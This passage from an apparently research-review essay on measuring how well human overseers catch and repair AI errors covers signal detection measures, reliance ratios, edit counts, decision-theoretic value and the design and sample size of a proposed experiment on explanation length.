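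If an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with later, the share is 0.85%. An explanation that halved the search time would halve the share. In this model, making errors easier to find improves quality, while making the AI more accurate mainly saves time. This result depends on an idealised search process and on workers knowing the AI's true error rate.

### Sensitivity and response bias

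Signal detection theory distinguishes better judgement from a greater readiness to report errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) recommend it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* for studying how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs, though researchers studying unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some impression of being wrong, and that the impression is stronger on average for outputs that really are wrong. The overseer reports an error whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and right outputs. Response bias, written *c*, describes where the overseer puts the threshold:

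*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. With a *d′* of 1 and no bias, a person judges 69% of outputs correctly. A positive *c* means the person is reluctant to report errors, and a negative *c* means they report errors readily.

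In the worked example, *d′* is 1.6 with the short explanation and 1.8 with the long one, while *c* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Most of the extra detection therefore comes from a lower threshold for reporting errors. If people with the short explanation were suspicious enough to raise false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, the theory predicts they would detect 64% of the errors, close to the 70% with the long explanation, and still take only a third as long. A manager could try to get this effect by asking overseers to report anything doubtful.

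#### Recalculating the experiment on response length

The same formulas give a clearer view of Friedman and colleagues' finding that people judged medium-length answers best:

| Response | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | *d′* | Rough 95% range for *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 28% | −0.1 | −0.8 to 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Long | 31% | 20% | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.7 |

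The ranges come from converting the published confidence intervals and treating the two rejection rates as independent. People given short responses were no more likely to reject wrong responses than right ones. The advantage of medium responses seems to be mostly in sensitivity, because people were reluctant to report errors regardless of response length.

But the estimates are too uncertain to justify recommending a length. The gap in *d′* between medium and long responses is about 0.7 (range −0.3 to 1.6), so there may be no difference. The gap between medium and short responses is about 1.1 (range 0.3 to 2.0). Even that range is probably too narrow, since so few responses were wrong and the statistical model did not allow for differences between participants.

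#### When detail makes a checker suspicious

Longer explanations can also change only the threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation came with customer reviews that contained the evidence of any error. Some also came with a description of how another AI had supposedly checked its choice.

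| Description of the checks | Errors detected | False alarms | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

Accuracy fell because the models became more likely to judge any recommendation wrong, although they were no worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced false alarms without changing the description of the checks, so length was not the only cause. The researchers calculate that when half of the recommendations are wrong, as in their experiment, a detailed description is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one in five were wrong, the figure would be about 60. The experiment included no human overseers, and the people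 in Friedman and colleagues' experiment had the opposite bias.

#### Small numbers and reversed labels

Researchers can't calculate *d′* directly for someone who catches every error, because *z*(100%) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of detected errors and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, and does the same for false alarms. But for someone who sees only two wrong outputs, the corrected detection rate can only be 17%, 50% or 83%. With so few errors per person, it is better to analyse everyone's judgements together in a model that allows for differences between people and outputs.

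Papers also differ in what they call a "hit". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. These definitions leave *d′* the same but reverse the sign of *c*. The paper also counts only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI, so its rates are not directly comparable with those above.

### What other measures leave out

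Researchers often summarise an intervention curve for a concept bottleneck model by the area under it, or equivalently by the model's average score over a series of corrections. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a concept bottleneck model for tracking brain tumours, averages the score over the first one to eight corrections. This rewards models that improve quickly, but a model that starts with a high score can get a high average without improving. An average can also hide corrections that lower the score. When the researchers corrected *TRACE*'s concepts in random order, its score fell below the uncorrected level after more than two corrections. Neither the curve nor the area under it accounts for the overseer's time or mistakes.

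Another approach compares people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions of two common ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

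Both ratios are necessary. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised the first and lowered the second. Even together, the ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong. If someone then uses the explanation to find the AI's mistake and work out the right answer, neither ratio counts it, although this is what an overseer should do. The ratios also require people to answer before they see the AI's output, which is rarely practical when reviewing an agent's work.

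A score that combines right and wrong advice can also rise when people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people catch errors.

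#### Counting edits

Researchers have long measured the effort translators put into correcting machine translations. They divide this effort into the time spent, the number of edits and the mental work. A common measure of edits is HTER, the rate of changes needed to turn the machine's translation into the corrected one. Unlike most measures of reliance, HTER is based on actual repairs.

The number of edits is a poor measure of effort, though. If the gas company's overseer changes £85 to £110, the edit takes a second, but finding the right price may take ten minutes. *MindCopilot* (2026) makes a similar criticism of measures that count changed characters, because a factual correction then counts the same as a trivial change. Counting edits also leaves out the work of deciding that nothing needs changing. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed professional editors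 as they corrected sentences, some of which a grammar tool had already revised. Deciding whether a sentence needed correction was among the biggest influences on how long they took.

People also differ in how much they think they should change. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), language-technology experts made more edits than translators, and the two groups' HTER scores differed by more than ten points. The researchers suggest the translators were more used to following guidelines for this kind of work. More edits may therefore mean worse output, a more thorough overseer or unnecessary changes.

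#### The value of better decisions

Decision theory measures an explanation by how much it improves the results of people's decisions. The best possible improvement is:

value of information = expected result with the best use of the information − expected result of the best fixed policy

Suppose a reviewer loses 3 points for missing an error and 1 point for sending any output back for correction. If one output in five is wrong, approving everything loses an average of 0.6 points per output and sending everything back loses 1, so the best fixed policy is to approve everything. If the available information were enough to identify every error, a reviewer who used it perfectly would send back only the wrong outputs and lose an average of 0.2. An explanation can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.4 points. With the detection and false-alarm rates from the worked example, the short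 explanation reduces it by 0.16 and the long one by 0.20, or 40% and 50% of the maximum.

This approach makes the harms explicit and shows whether a task leaves any room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* also proves that an ideal decision-maker who has all the model's input and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. An explanation can only help because people don't use that information perfectly, so the theoretical value has to be compared with what real people achieve. But the basic calculation leaves out reading time, so the long explanation looks better even though it takes three times as long to read.

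In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide the remaining loss into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. This resembles the distinction between bias and sensitivity, but measures both by their consequences. However, their ideal decision-maker can choose only between the person's first answer and the AI's, so the method cannot measure the value of a repair that neither proposed.

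#### Trust and preference

Ratings are easy to collect and may predict whether people will use a system, but they are weak evidence of whether people correct it well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that people may place high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

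People may also fail to notice help that works. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to correct machine translations, some with possible errors highlighted. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the critical errors the researchers had planted, but most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because only three translators in each language worked with each type of highlight. The study is a good model for measuring correction because the researchers logged every keystroke, timed the work and asked other translators to assess the final text.

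### A decisive experiment

To find out whether length or content matters, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other fixed. It could randomly assign overseers to six groups, all of which review the same outputs:

| Group | Length of explanation | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 2 | 50 words | Every step that determined the output |
| 3 | 100 words | The same steps |
| 4 | 200 words | The same steps |
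| 5 | 100 words | The main reason only, in more words |
| 6 | 100 words | The text from group 2, plus 50 words of evidence against the output |

Before the experiment, independent readers should confirm that groups 2, 3 and 4 receive the same facts. Whoever writes the evidence for group 6 must write it for both right and wrong outputs, without knowing which are which.

If groups 2 to 4 repair the same share of errors but take different amounts of time, the extra words only add time. If group 3 repairs more errors than group 5, completeness helps even at the same length. If group 6 does better than group 3, evidence about the output helps more than a fuller account of how the model produced it. If group 1 does as well as the rest, the explanations aren't worth reading for this task.

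#### Time and repairs

Each overseer should work in two sessions, in random order. One session has a fixed time limit and more outputs than anyone could finish, and the other has 40 outputs and no deadline. The software should record how long the explanation and the output are on screen, and separate time spent on correct outputs from time spent on wrong ones.

Without these records, researchers could mistake the effect of extra time for the effect of extra text. Lijo's model assumes that the chance of finding an error after a given time is:

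1 − *e*^(−time ÷ average search time)

Here *e* is the constant 2.718. If people find 50% of the errors in 30 seconds with a short explanation, this formula predicts that they would find 87.5% in 90 seconds. The long explanation in the worked example, with 70% detection in 90 seconds, would then make people worse at finding errors. The formula may not describe real overseers, who sometimes lack the knowledge to find an error however long they look. A further group should therefore use the short explanation for as long as others use the long one.

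Overseers must also correct the outputs they mark as wrong. Experts who don't know which group the work came from can then count the repaired errors, the failed repairs and the correct outputs that the overseer made wrong. Only a random sample of overseers could be asked to point out the fault in each output they reject, because asking everyone might make them search more carefully than they normally would.

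#### Realistic errors and expectations

Researchers should use errors the model actually made, as Bogani and colleagues did in their experiments on editing concepts, and include them about as often as they occur in real use. When natural errors are too rare, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors of the relevant type. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, so researchers should report the two separately.

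Studies should also report different types of error separately. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs that sometimes contained a planted mistake. Over a range of limits on how much it could check, it caught 89% of figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of the other types of mistake.

Overseers' beliefs about the error rate can also affect how well they catch errors. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true rate was 30%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but an experiment should give every group the same accurate information about the model's reliability. It should also give overseers enough time to practise, since Jain and colleagues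 found that practice could remove the benefit of an explanation.

#### How many people?

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in error detection from 50% to 60%, using the usual 5% significance level. If every judgement were independent, each group would have to judge about 390 wrong outputs. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, which increases the number:

judgements needed = 390 × [1 + (wrong outputs per person − 1) × correlation]

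If 10% of the 40 outputs in a batch are wrong, each person sees four errors. With a correlation of 0.1, each group then needs about 510 judgements of wrong outputs, or 130 people. The six main groups together need nearly 800 people. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, each group needs about 215 people. The studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* averaged 309 participants each, and 20 of the 22 used people without relevant expertise.

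The experiment also needs many different wrong outputs, so that one obvious mistake can't decide the result. Detecting differences in time may require even larger samples. Lijo calculates that a study of 16 software developers and 246 tasks could reliably detect a change in working time of about 25%, but would have needed about 1,350 tasks, and more developers, to detect a change of 10%.

Before collecting data, the researchers should choose values for the harm of a missed error, a failed repair and a false alarm, and use them to calculate net benefit per hour. They should also publish the separate rates and times, so that a hospital and a gas company can each repeat the calculation with their own values.
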